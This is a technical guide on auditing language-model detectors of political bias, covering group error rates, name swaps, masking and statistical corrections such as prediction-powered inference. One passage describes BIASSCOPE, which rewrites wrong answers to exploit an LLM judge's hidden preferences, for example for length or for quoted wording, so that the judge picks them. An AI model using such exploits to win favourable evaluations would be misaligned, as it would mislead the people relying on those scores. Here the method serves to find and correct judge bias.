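Choosing the detector with the best F1 score would not have helped. Across the five concepts, F1 had no significant correlation with how far a detector's result on satire was from the human one. Within single concepts, detectors with better F1 scores seemed to have larger errors. I put little weight on that finding, because the 20 detectors come from only four models, all from 2024, and the work is an extended abstract that shows mainly one concept. I find it much easier to accept that a good F1 score doesn't ensure a small error, since Detectors 1 and 2 have the same F1 score.

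### Google's guidance

*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes advice that Google published in October 2026 on auditing models that judge other models' output. Google recommends scoring the same output several times to see whether the results are stable, and comparing the judge with human experts using measures that correct for chance agreement. It also recommends using several judges, either by giving each one a single criterion or by running at least two different models on the same output.

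This advice is sensible, but Detector 2 could pass all three checks. It might give identical labels every time, and its kappa of 0.69 would satisfy many researchers. A second model would expose its lean only if that model didn't share it. Stability is particularly weak evidence that a detector is unbiased. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges from nine providers and found that judges with highly consistent results across repeated runs often had a strong preference for answers in a certain position. Google's advice is for companies checking whether their products' answers are good. An auditor comparing political groups also needs to test whether the errors favour one side.

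### Error rates by group

The simplest such test uses the human labels that the auditor already has. For each group, the auditor subtracts the misses from the false alarms and divides by the number of texts:

net error = (false alarms − misses) / texts in the group

Detector 2 has a net error of −10 points on the left and +10 on the right. The 20-point difference equals the false gap in its report. For scores instead of labels, the equivalent of net error is the detector's score minus the human score, averaged across items. *Validating LLM-generated political networks with survey-reported partisan exposure* (2026) calls this the mean signed deviation and calculates it separately by gender, religion, past vote and other traits. It is positive when the model overestimates and negative when it underestimates.

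The auditor should also report misses and false alarms separately, because they may cancel out only by coincidence. Detector 1's net error is zero only because 20% of the articles are biased. If half of them were, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a net error of about −9 points. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) likewise distinguishes models that apply a harmful label too rarely from those that apply it too often, since the first group produces underestimates of how common the harm is and the second produces overestimates.

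A simple error rate doesn't show whether the errors favour one side. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) tested whether a model disagreed more with annotators from some demographic groups than with others. It ran 21 tests on three datasets and used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests so that chance alone seldom produces a positive result. None of the differences was significant after the correction. The largest was in a dataset where the model disagreed with 38% of Black evaluators' labels and 23% to 30% of other groups' labels.

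The paper concludes that on the other two datasets the model's error doesn't differ between groups. That is too strong, because a test with a strict threshold and small groups can easily miss a real difference. The test also counted disagreements without regard to their direction, so a model that was too harsh by one group's standards and too lenient by another's could have passed.

Finding a lean takes many labels. With 100 human-labelled articles per group, Detector 2's lean of 20 points has a 95% confidence interval of about 12 to 28 points, so the auditor would notice it. But the auditor couldn't distinguish a lean of 5 points from chance, because the margin of error is about 9 points for a detector that is wrong 10% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a lean that small, the auditor would need around 630 articles per group. An auditor who finds no significant lean with 200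 labels should therefore report how large a lean could have gone undetected.

### Errors linked to several traits

Tabloid articles may be shorter, more often about crime and more right-wing than broadsheet articles, and any of these differences could cause the detector's mistakes. An auditor can separate their effects with a regression, a statistical model that estimates how the error changes with each trait while the others stay fixed.

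Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2023), in *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, tested whether models' errors were systematic, using interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi neighbours about their hopes for their eldest child. Trained sociologists had labelled 789 of the 2,407 interviews. Ashwin and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama 2 apply 19 of the sociologists' labels, then regressed each model's errors on traits such as refugee status, education, income and the child's sex. They used an F-test to check whether the traits together predicted the errors better than chance.

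The errors favoured one side on many of the labels. Small models that Ashwin and colleagues trained on the sociologists' labels failed the test on only one label out of 19, about what chance would produce at a 5% threshold.

GPT-3.5's labels were 91% accurate overall, but the errors changed some of the conclusions. According to the sociologists' labels, refugees were more likely than locals to have low educational ambitions for their child. This difference disappeared in GPT-3.5's labels. GPT-3.5's labels also showed a link between low ambitions and having a son as the eldest child, which was absent from the sociologists' labels.

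These models are long out of date, but the test works with any detector. It can't explain the errors it finds. Some interviews were in Rohingya, and the transcribers wrote them down in Bengali before a machine translated them into English, so refugees' answers may have lost more accuracy before they reached the models. The regression also covers only recorded traits, so it would miss a bias that depended on an unrecorded one, such as sarcasm.

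### Swapping names

In a swap test, the auditor changes a name, party or country in a text, leaves everything else alone, and checks whether the model's label changes. The test needs no human labels. Wang and Song ran this kind of test with sentences about seven groups and found the weaker detection of hatred toward women.

Suppose an auditor takes 200 articles about politicians and makes a Democratic and a Republican version of each. The detector gives both versions the same label in 170 cases. It flags only the Republican version in 24 cases and only the Democratic one in 6, so it flags Republican versions 9 percentage points more often. If the detector had no lean, the 30 cases with different labels would split roughly evenly, and a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about once in 700 audits. If the split had been 15 to 15, the auditor would have learned that the detector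 is unstable but doesn't lean.

The test works only if the two versions deserve the same label, and changing only a name does not guarantee this. "The Republican senator defended her party's abortion ban" becomes false, or at least strange, if "Republican" is changed to "Democratic". A detector that flags the second version may be reacting to the inaccuracy.

The swaps by Abboud and colleagues, which tested the audited models rather than the detector, had this problem. In 22% of the pairs about countries in conflict or tension, Qwen3.5-122B rejected the scenario's premise for only one of the two countries. A model trained on text about the war in Ukraine will probably treat a Russian attack on Ukraine as more plausible than the reverse. Telling the models to assume that all the stated facts were accurate lowered Qwen3.5-122B's bias score by about 1.1 points, about half the gap between that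 score and its score on the control pairs. Moving the scenarios from the future to 2023, where they conflict more obviously with real events, raised the bias score of the larger Qwen3.5-397B by 1.2 points.

Counting such rejections as bias is reasonable for an audited system, because users who ask about different countries get different analyses. But if an auditor found the same pattern in a detector, they would need to know whether the detector was reacting to the country or to the false premise, because the remedies differ. Using fictional events and minor politicians with invented names reduces this problem.

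Swapping names also tests only how a detector reacts to names. A detector might treat "pro-life" as loaded and "pro-choice" as neutral, and swapping names would not reveal this because both versions of the article use the same wording. Testing for it requires swapping vocabulary and arguments too, but it is much harder to write a left-wing and a right-wing argument that deserve exactly the same score.

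### Hiding names

Masking replaces names with neutral labels, so the auditor can compare the detector's judgments with and without the names. Abboud and colleagues had both of their detectors rescore 1,050 pairs of answers after replacing the countries with "Country X" and "Country Y". They also replaced capitals, leaders and characteristic places. When they replaced only the country names, GLM-4.7 could still identify both countries in 45% of the active-conflict pairs, compared with 10% after full masking.

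Masking barely changed the amount of bias that Claude found. On the 15-point scale, scores fell by 0.25 points for countries in conflict or tension and by 0.05 for fictional countries. Rescoring unmasked pairs produced no change on average, so the effect is probably real but small.

Claude's verdicts about *who* benefited were much less stable. The table includes only pairs in which Claude named one side as favoured, and gives the share of each country's pairs that favoured it.

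| Country | Names visible | Names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | 78% | 50% |
| United States | 79% | 54% |
| South Korea | 84% | 65% |
| Ukraine | 82% | 72% |

These percentages are imprecise because some are based on only about 30 pairs. But an audit's finding of a strong lean toward Israel would have depended heavily on the detector being able to identify which country was Israel. The results for eleven of the 24 countries moved toward balance like this.

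Masking doesn't show whether the judgment of the visible or the hidden version is right. Claude may have had sympathies that affected its judgment, or it may have used relevant knowledge, for example to recognise that an answer described a place misleadingly. Abboud and colleagues say their design can't separate the two, and they report the directions without drawing firm conclusions. Masking also can't remove every clue. A text about a trade war over semiconductors may identify its countries without naming them, and removing all such details might leave nothing to judge.

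### Other checks in Poli-Bias

Abboud and colleagues tested their detector, Claude, more thoroughly than most auditors do. They also used a second detector, which gave much higher scores but led to the same statistical conclusion in 19 of 21 comparisons, such as whether a model scored higher on conflict and tension pairs than on controls. This is good evidence that the results of the comparisons don't depend on Claude alone.

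Two master's students also scored 50 pairs without seeing the detectors' scores. Half of the pairs were random, and the other half were those on which the detectors disagreed most. On the random half, the students' kappa with each other was 0.81, and Claude's kappa with them was 0.69. Across all 50 pairs, on a scale from 0 to 3, Claude's scores in each category were about 0.3 points lower than the students', and GLM's were about half a point higher. The right level is therefore probably between the two detectors' scores, although the pairs chosen for disagreement exaggerate the gap.

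When the students and Claude both named a favoured country, they named the same one 96% of the time. This could be because Claude's verdicts about direction were right, or because the students, who saw the real country names, had the same sympathies as Claude. Having the students score masked versions of other pairs would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

### Texts with a known answer

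An auditor can also give the detector texts whose correct score is known in advance. Khetan and Khetan (2026), in *PoliticsBench*, did this before measuring the politics of eight chatbots in role-play scenarios. Their scale runs from −100 (right) to +100 (left). Because any detector may lean, they chose three that had seemed to differ in their own politics: Grok 4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each scored one clearly left-leaning answer, one clearly right-leaning answer and one balanced answer. The averages were as follows:

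- left-leaning answer: +50.1
- right-leaning answer: −62.3
- balanced answer: +15.5

The detectors clearly distinguished the three answers but scored the balanced one well to the left of zero. Their scores for it varied little, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points, so choosing detectors with different political leanings did not cancel the error.

Seven of the chatbots had average scores between about +25 and +39, while Grok scored −7.8, which was not significantly different from zero. If a balanced answer scores +15.5 rather than 0, then Claude's +24.8 is about 9 points left of balanced, and Grok is about 23 points right of it.

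The three control answers are too few to justify such a correction. The "balanced" answer may have leaned slightly left. The rubric may also have pushed its score left, since it scores traits such as egalitarianism and deference to authority, and an ordinary friendly answer could easily show more egalitarianism than deference. Khetan and Khetan infer from the uneven scores that the detectors "strongly penalize right responses", but the right-leaning answer may simply have been more extreme than the left-leaning one.

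With more controls, the auditor could start to distinguish these explanations. If the scores of balanced texts typically vary by 20 points, a single text's score is uncertain by about 39 points either way, and the average of 50 scores by less than 6. People with different politics should agree that the texts are balanced before the detector scores them. The texts should also cover all the audit's topics, because a detector can lean left on immigration and right on trade.

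Another kind of control uses pairs of answers that should show no difference in bias. Abboud and colleagues reworded only the opening line of a prompt, keeping its meaning and the countries' roles the same, and had Claude compare the new answer with the old one. On the items about conflict and tension, these pairs scored an average of 2.54 for bias, compared with 3.78 when the countries were swapped, so about two thirds of the apparent bias appeared without any change of country.

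Control texts tend to be easier to classify than real ones, because people who write a "clearly left-wing" answer usually make its slant obvious. A detector can therefore get every control right and still favour one side on the subtle articles that make up most of an audit. It helps to include real articles on which a politically mixed group of annotators agreed.

### Order, length and formatting

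Some non-political features still create a political gap because one side's texts have more of them. For example, a detector that gives better scores to texts with bullet points will favour whichever chatbot or campaign uses them most.

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik measured such preferences in five models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Most favoured text with formatting such as headings and lists over plain prose, far more strongly than they favoured the first or second position. Llama and two Gemini models preferred longer answers, Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. Norman and colleagues found only a very small preference for longer answers among their 21 judges, so this preference may be fading, but the auditor still has to test the chosen detector.

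The auditor can test the effect of formatting by removing the headings and bullet points from a sample of texts and scoring both versions. They can test the effect of order by reversing each pair, as Abboud and colleagues did. In that study, Claude gave the same total score in both orders for only 44% of pairs, with an average difference of 0.83 points.

Length is harder to isolate, because a longer text usually says more. Cutting texts to the same length may remove the sentence that made one of them slanted, or the counter-argument that made it fair. It is better to compare texts that already have similar lengths, or to add neutral sentences to the shorter one. Even then, the test can detect only a preference for length, so the auditor has to suspect that preference beforehand.

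### Searching for unknown biases

Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BIASSCOPE*, had a second model look for biases that nobody had suspected. Their method uses pairs of answers in which one is right and the other wrong, and works roughly as follows:

1. A "teacher" model rewrites the wrong answer to exploit a known bias, such as a preference for long answers, but keeps it wrong.
2. The tested detector chooses between the two answers. When it picks the wrong one, it explains why, and then explains its reasoning in more depth.
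3. The teacher reads these explanations, suggests what other biases might be behind the mistakes, and merges suggestions that overlap.
4. The teacher rewrites a separate set of wrong answers to exploit each suggested bias. If the detector makes more mistakes than before, the bias goes on the list.
5. The process repeats with the longer list, up to four times.

Lai and colleagues started from seven known biases and found between 14 and 48 biases that passed this test in each of seven small models. These include preferences for novel information and for answers that repeat the source's exact words. Rewriting the wrong answers to exploit these biases raised the error rate by 6.9 percentage points on average.

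The number of biases is by itself a poor measure of a detector. For Llama 3.1 8B it was 29, 19 or 9 depending on the teacher model, and it also grew with the amount of data. More importantly, a bias counted if it raised the error rate at all, with no test of statistical significance. A rewrite with no real effect would still raise the error rate about half the time, so some of the listed biases are probably noise.

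Length may explain much of the rest. On another dataset, the rewrites raised Llama's error rate from 24.9% to 46.4%. When Lai and colleagues cut the rewritten answers back to about their original length, the rate fell to 27.9%. That eliminated 86% of the increase, though they emphasise that the rate was still above the original. The cuts may also have removed some of the material that exploited the bias, so the result doesn't show how much of the effect was due to length.

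None of the tasks involved political slant, where there is seldom a right answer to start from. An auditor could adapt the idea by collecting articles on which the detector and a politically mixed group of annotators disagree, then prompting a model to list what the articles have in common. A possible explanation might be that the detector flags emotional quotations or regional slang. The auditor would then test each explanation on new articles, using a significance threshold adjusted for the number of explanations tested. People should also read the disagreements, because a model with the same bias as the detector is unlikely to identify it.

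## Correcting and reporting the audit's figures

An auditor who knows a detector's sensitivity and specificity can work backwards from the rate it reports to the true rate. Solving the classical misclassification relationship for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The numerator is the observed rate minus the false positive rate, which is the share of unbiased texts that the detector flags. The denominator is the share of biased texts that it flags minus the false positive rate, so it measures how well the detector tells biased texts from unbiased ones.

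Take again the two groups that both have a true rate of 10%, for which the detector reported 12.5% and 21.5% because its specificity was lower for group B. Correcting each group with its own specificity removes the false gap:

- Group A: (0.125 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.075 / 0.75 = 10%
- Group B: (0.215 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.065 / 0.65 = 10%

An auditor who checks the detector on one mixed sample will instead find a single specificity of about 90%. Correcting both groups with this figure gives 3.6% for A and 16.4% for B. The average of the two is still right, which might reassure the auditor, but the false gap has grown from 9 points to almost 13. A pooled correction divides every difference by the same number, here 0.70, so it enlarges false gaps just as much as real ones. A pooled correction is safe only if the detector's error rates are the same in both groups.

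### The cost of estimating the error rates

In a real audit, nobody knows the exact error rates. Suppose people label a random 200 texts from each group, of which about 20 are biased, and the detector labels another 10,000 from each. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the uncertainty of the corrected rate:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + t² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

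Here p is the observed rate, t is the corrected rate, n is the number of texts that only the detector labelled, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of unbiased and biased texts in the human-labelled sample. Labelling more texts with the detector shrinks only the first term in the brackets.

In the example, the corrected rates are 10% ± 4.6 points for A and 10% ± 7.8 points for B, so the corrected gap is 0 ± 9 points. The uncorrected gap was 9 ± 1 points, so the correction makes the estimate accurate but much less precise.

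Uncertainty about the specificity accounts for 86% of the variance in group B, because nine in ten texts are unbiased and each could be a false alarm. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot sample first, then dividing the remaining human labels between biased and unbiased texts to make the interval as short as possible. Their shortcut for finding the best division assumes a nearly perfect detector. For group B, it gives about three unbiased texts for each biased one, but the full variance formula gives eight, so it's better to use the full formula.

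In simulations with 200 human labels, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while intervals calculated from the detector's labels alone almost never did. GPT-4.1 mini was also used to estimate how often people preferred each of six older chatbots to its rivals. Correcting these estimates with a tenth of the available human votes removed nearly all the bias, but the intervals were still 18 to 27 points wide.

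The denominator approaches zero as a detector gets closer to flagging biased and unbiased texts equally often, and small mistakes in the estimates then cause large errors in the corrected rate. For example, if 10% of texts are biased, a detector with a sensitivity of 55% and a specificity of 50% flags 50.5% of all texts. The corrected rate is 36% if the auditor's estimate of the specificity is two percentage points too high, and −50% if it is two points too low. When sensitivity and specificity add up to exactly 1, the labels contain no information about bias, so no formula can recover the true rate from them.

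Good detectors can produce negative corrected rates too. If the detector flags 4% of a newspaper's articles and its estimated false positive rate is 5%, the numerator is negative. Lee and colleagues replace such values with zero. The auditor should also publish the original value, because a clearly negative one suggests that the false positive rate measured on the human-labelled sample doesn't apply to the audited texts.

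### When human labels alone are better

The 400 human labels in the example can also measure the gap without a detector. The result is 0 ± 5.9 points, considerably more precise than the corrected figure.

The correction often fails to beat human labels alone. Lee and colleagues worked out when it does better, assuming plenty of human labels and unlimited detector labels. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above 85% even in the easiest case, when half the texts are biased. When 10% of texts are biased, both must be about 93%. None of the seven models they tested on human votes about chatbots met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. The much weaker GPT-4.1 mini met it on another set of comparisons, so the task matters as well as the model.

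Some audits only have to show that a rate is below a limit, and *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this. Suppose a company has to show that fewer than 15% of its chatbot's answers are biased, and its detector has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. If exactly 15% of the answers were biased, the detector would flag 16.25% of all answers. The test sets the passing limit below 16.25% to allow for chance in both the detector's labels and the estimated error rates. With 10,000 detector labels, 200 human labels (20 of them "biased") and a 5% risk of wrongly passing, the chatbot passes only if the detector flags less than 13.0% of its answers.

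If the company knew the detector's error rates exactly, the limit would be 15.6%. Feng and colleagues call the power lost by having to estimate those rates the "oracle gap", and more human labels are the main way to reduce it. In their experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe chatbot answers, the test beat human labels alone only when the detector was good enough. They also warn against choosing a detector with the same human labels later used to measure its error rates, because the detector that does best on those texts will have done so partly by luck.

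### Combining many detector labels with a few human ones

*Prediction-powered inference* measures the detector's average error directly, without estimating sensitivity or specificity. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give this estimator for a mean:

corrected mean = detector's mean on the texts without human labels − mean of (detector − human) on the texts with human labels

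The method works for scores as well as for yes-or-no labels, where the mean is the rate of bias. Suppose a detector rates 10,000 chatbot answers from −3 (left) to +3 (right), and the average is +0.40. People rate another 200 randomly chosen answers and average +0.15, while the detector averages +0.50 on the same 200. The detector's ratings are therefore 0.35 points too far right on average, and the corrected mean is 0.40 − 0.35 = +0.05.

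The corrected mean is lower than the human average because the detector's scores show that the 200 answers happened to lean further right than the rest. The 95% confidence interval is:

corrected mean ± 1.96 × √(variance of (detector − human)/n + variance of detector/N)

where n is the number of texts with human labels and N the number without. If the differences between detector and human have a standard deviation of 0.8, and the detector's and people's scores each have one of 1.2, the result is +0.05 ± 0.11. The human ratings alone would give +0.15 ± 0.17. The detector alone would give +0.40 ± 0.02, a seemingly certain lean to the right.

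The method helps only if the differences between detector and human vary less than the human labels themselves. In group B they vary more, because the detector raises so many false alarms. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by giving the detector a weight between 0, which ignores it, and 1, which is the original method. The data determine the weight, and the result is "essentially never worse" than human labels alone or the original method. Here is how the methods compare on the two groups, with 200 human labels and 10,000 detector labels from each:

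| Method | Expected gap | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 9 points | ±1.0 |
| Human labels alone | 0 | ±5.9 |
| Separate rate corrections | 0 | ±9.0 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0 | ±6.4 |
| The same with the best weights | 0 | ±4.8 |

The best weights are about 0.6 for group A and 0.3 for group B. With them, the 20,000 detector labels are worth about as much as 100 extra human labels per group. That saves some human labeling, but much less than most people would expect from a detector with 89% accuracy.

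Prediction-powered inference needs a random sample of human labels from the audited texts, and the auditor must finish the prompt before using those labels. Reusing an old sample can produce a large error. For example, half of the texts in last year's sample might be biased, compared with 10% of this year's. A detector with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% flags 12.5% of this year's texts. On last year's sample, its figure was 7.5 points too low, so the method adds 7.5 points and gives 20%, double the true rate. Lee and colleagues point out that the rate correction still gives 10% here, because it depends only on sensitivity and specificity. However, those can also change, for instance if this year's bias is subtler.

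### Correcting each text's label

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed *design-based supervised learning*, which corrects labels one text at a time. This suits auditors who want to use the labels in a regression, for example to separate the effect of the newspaper from the effects of topic and length. It works as follows:

1. People label a random sample in which every text had a known chance of selection.
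2. The auditor splits all the texts into five parts. For each part, they use the human labels in the other four to train a statistical model that predicts the human label from the detector's label and traits such as newspaper and topic.
3. A text without a human label gets this prediction as its corrected label. A text with a human label gets: prediction + (human label − prediction) / chance of selection.
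4. The auditor analyses the corrected labels like ordinary data.

Suppose each article had a 2% chance of being selected for labelling, and the prediction for one selected article is 0.3. If people label it biased (1), its corrected label is 0.3 + 0.7/0.02 = 35.3. If they label it unbiased (0), its corrected label is 0.3 − 0.3/0.02 = −14.7. These values are meaningless for a single article, but each labelled article represents 50, so the averages come out right even if the predictions are poor.

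Texts can have different chances of selection, so the method works with samples that contain extra flagged articles, as long as every text has some chance of being selected.

Egami and colleagues tested the method by estimating rates in existing datasets, with 100 human labels each and an older model, Flan-UL2, as the detector. On misinformation, the detector was 78% accurate and its estimated rate was off by 9 points. The detector's uncorrected 95% intervals contained the true rate in fewer than 1% of simulations, compared with 96% for the corrected intervals. The typical error was 4.3 points after correction and 5.0 with human labels alone. On toxicity, where the detector was only 57% accurate, the errors were 4.9 and 5.0, so adding the detector to the human labels did no harm but barely improved the estimate.

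### Do corrections prevent wrong conclusions?

Baumann and colleagues compared 21 ways of using human labels to avoid wrong conclusions about differences between groups of texts. They varied which texts people labelled, how they chose the model, and whether they used the human labels alone, combined them with the model's labels, or combined the two and applied a correction.

The false positive rate was about 10% with 100 human labels and no model. Mixing human and model labels without a correction gave a rate of 30% to 40%. Replacing 100 of 10,000 model labels with human ones removes only about 1% of the model's mistakes. Design-based supervised learning and a related method, confidence-driven inference, both greatly reduced false positives. Confidence-driven inference, which has people label more of the texts that the model is likely to get wrong, reached the intended 5% with 100 human labels.

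The corrections also increased the share of real differences that researchers missed, by up to 60 percentage points compared with the uncorrected mixtures. Much of this increase occurs because accurate margins of error are wider. In the two-group example, the detector alone has a margin of ±1 point, so a real gap of 4 points would look significant, but it usually would not with a corrected estimate.

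Human labels alone also beat the corrections, which is a more serious finding. With 1,000 human labels, the overall risk of a wrong conclusion was about 20%, lower on average than with any technique that used a model. This seems to conflict with the theory behind *PPI++*, in which a well-weighted detector should do essentially no harm. The size of the datasets may partly explain the conflict. Baumann and colleagues used at most 10,000 texts per task and let people label up to 70% of them, so 1,000 human labels covered between 10% and 70% of the texts. That left the model with little to add, but it would have more to add in an audit of 100,000 answers.

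Other tests found a better trade-off. Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, used four datasets and four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They checked how close each method came to the result from labelling every text by hand. On average, both prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning came closer than the available human labels alone. Design-based supervised learning was usually the better of the two, but on a misinformation dataset it did worse than human labels alone at every sample size, and the researchers could not find out why. Both methods became unstable with fewer than 200 human labels. (Egami and colleagues managed with 100, but for simple rates instead of regressions with four traits.)

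A detector's labels also become more useful if they include its uncertainty. In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) asked three models for the probability of each possible label, such as 60% opinion and 40% factual, and compared using these probabilities with using only the most likely label. One of their datasets contains 3,575 sentences from left-wing, centrist and right-wing news outlets. Five people had judged whether each sentence was factual, the writer's opinion or a mixture. Wang and Li used this dataset to estimate how much the left-wing and right-wing outlets differed from the centrist ones.

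Estimates from 100 human-labeled sentences alone had a typical error of 12.4 points. Adding Qwen3-32B's most likely labels through prediction-powered inference left the error at 12.4, but using the model's probabilities instead reduced it to 9.8. Without any human labels, the probabilities gave a larger error than the most likely labels (16.8 points against 12.3), so they are useful for correction but don't replace it. Across all three datasets and all three models, design-based supervised learning with probabilities gave errors 8% to 21% smaller than those from human labels alone.

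This is a better trade-off than Baumann and colleagues found, and it takes almost no extra effort, because the auditor only has to ask for probabilities in the prompt. But the auditor still needs human labels. The corrected intervals for the news outlets were still about 40 points wide, so a 15-point difference between left-wing and centrist outlets could easily have been due to chance.

The number of human labels required depends mainly on how precise the audit needs to be. Under the confidence interval formula, precision depends mostly on the number of human labels and hardly at all on their share of the collection. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* suggests that labelling 5% to 10% of the texts is typically enough. That would mean at least 7,400 labels for a collection of 148,000 texts and as few as 50 for one of 1,000, and neither number is a sensible target in itself.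 An auditor can instead put the results of a pilot sample into the formula and calculate how many labels would be needed to detect the smallest gap that matters.

### When the human labels need correcting too

All these methods assume the human labels are correct. If annotators mistake harmless dialect for abuse, the correction moves a more accurate detector's results toward the annotators' error.

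*Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) extends the method to audits in which ordinary annotators label a sample and an expert reviews part of it. The expert's labels first correct the annotators' labels, and the result then corrects the detector's. In simulations and tests on comments from Wikipedia discussions, the intervals were as reliable as those from the expert's labels alone, and the errors were 10% to 17% smaller when the annotators' labels contained useful information.

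The expert must review some texts on which the annotators agree, chosen at random with a known probability. Many projects send only disagreements to an expert, which saves money but never reveals the mistakes that annotators share. The method also treats the expert's judgment as the truth. In a political audit, a panel with mixed politics would be a better final authority than one person.

### What to publish

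A reader should be able to repeat the audit, recalculate its figures and see how much they depend on the auditor's choices. That requires the following:

- The exact version of the detector, its settings and the dates on which it ran. Fang and colleagues warn that hosted models may change silently and that old versions can become unavailable, so a product name alone doesn't identify the detector.
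- The full detector prompt, word for word, with its examples and answer options. A summary is not enough, because prompts with the same meaning can produce different labels.
- The taxonomy and rubric, including every threshold. A reader who wouldn't count a refusal as bias needs to know that the auditor did.
- Every model, prompt and setting that the auditor tried, with the results. If only the final choice appears, nobody can tell a planned analysis from the most striking of twenty.
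- How many people labelled texts, who they were, how the auditor chose the texts, and how well the people agreed before any discussion. Without this, a reader can't judge whether a detector's kappa of 0.4 is poor or close to the best possible.
- The detector's misses and false alarms in each group, as counts. A sensitivity of 80% sounds precise, but if it comes from 16 of 20 biased texts, the true figure could be anywhere from about 58% to 92%.
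- Corrected and uncorrected figures, with intervals for both. A large difference between them warns the reader that the finding depends on a small number of human labels.
- Results from at least one other detector, corrected with that detector's own error rates. If two detectors disagree before correction and agree after it, the disagreement was probably about strictness. If they still disagree, the human sample may be too small to settle the matter.
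- The individual human and detector labels, with the code. Other people can then apply a different correction. If copyright or privacy prevents the auditor from publishing the texts, the labels are still useful without them.

The main finding can still be short, but it needs to include the corrected difference, because a headline that gave only the raw rates would be wrong. For the two-group example, the finding might read: "The detector flagged 12.5% of A's articles and 21.5% of B's. After correction with 200 human-labelled articles from each, the estimated difference is 0 points (95% interval: −4.8 to +4.8)."

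### Rechecking after an update

Many audits run monthly or yearly, and a new version of the detector can create a false trend. Suppose an update lowers the specificity from 95% to 93% while the share of a newspaper's articles that are biased stays at 10%. The observed rate rises from 12.5% to 14.3%, which looks like an increase in the newspaper's bias.

After an update, the auditor should first have the new version label several thousand old texts and compare the results with the stored labels. This needs no human work or access to the old version. In the example, the new version would flag about 180 more texts per 10,000, which is easy to notice. It's also worth running this check regularly on a fixed set of texts, in case the developer changes the model without announcing it.

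To learn which version is right, the auditor has to rescore the human-labelled sample and re-estimate the error rates for each group, because comparing old and new labels can't show this. With only 180 unbiased texts, a two-point fall in specificity means three or four extra false alarms, so a small sample will often miss it. If the new error rates are clearly different, the auditor should rescore the earlier texts with the new version and publish a revised series, since joining old and new figures in one chart would mix changes in the newspaper with changes in the detector. An auditor who uses an open-weight model can avoid most of this by keeping a copy of the original version, but still has to renew the human-labelled sample as the audited texts change.
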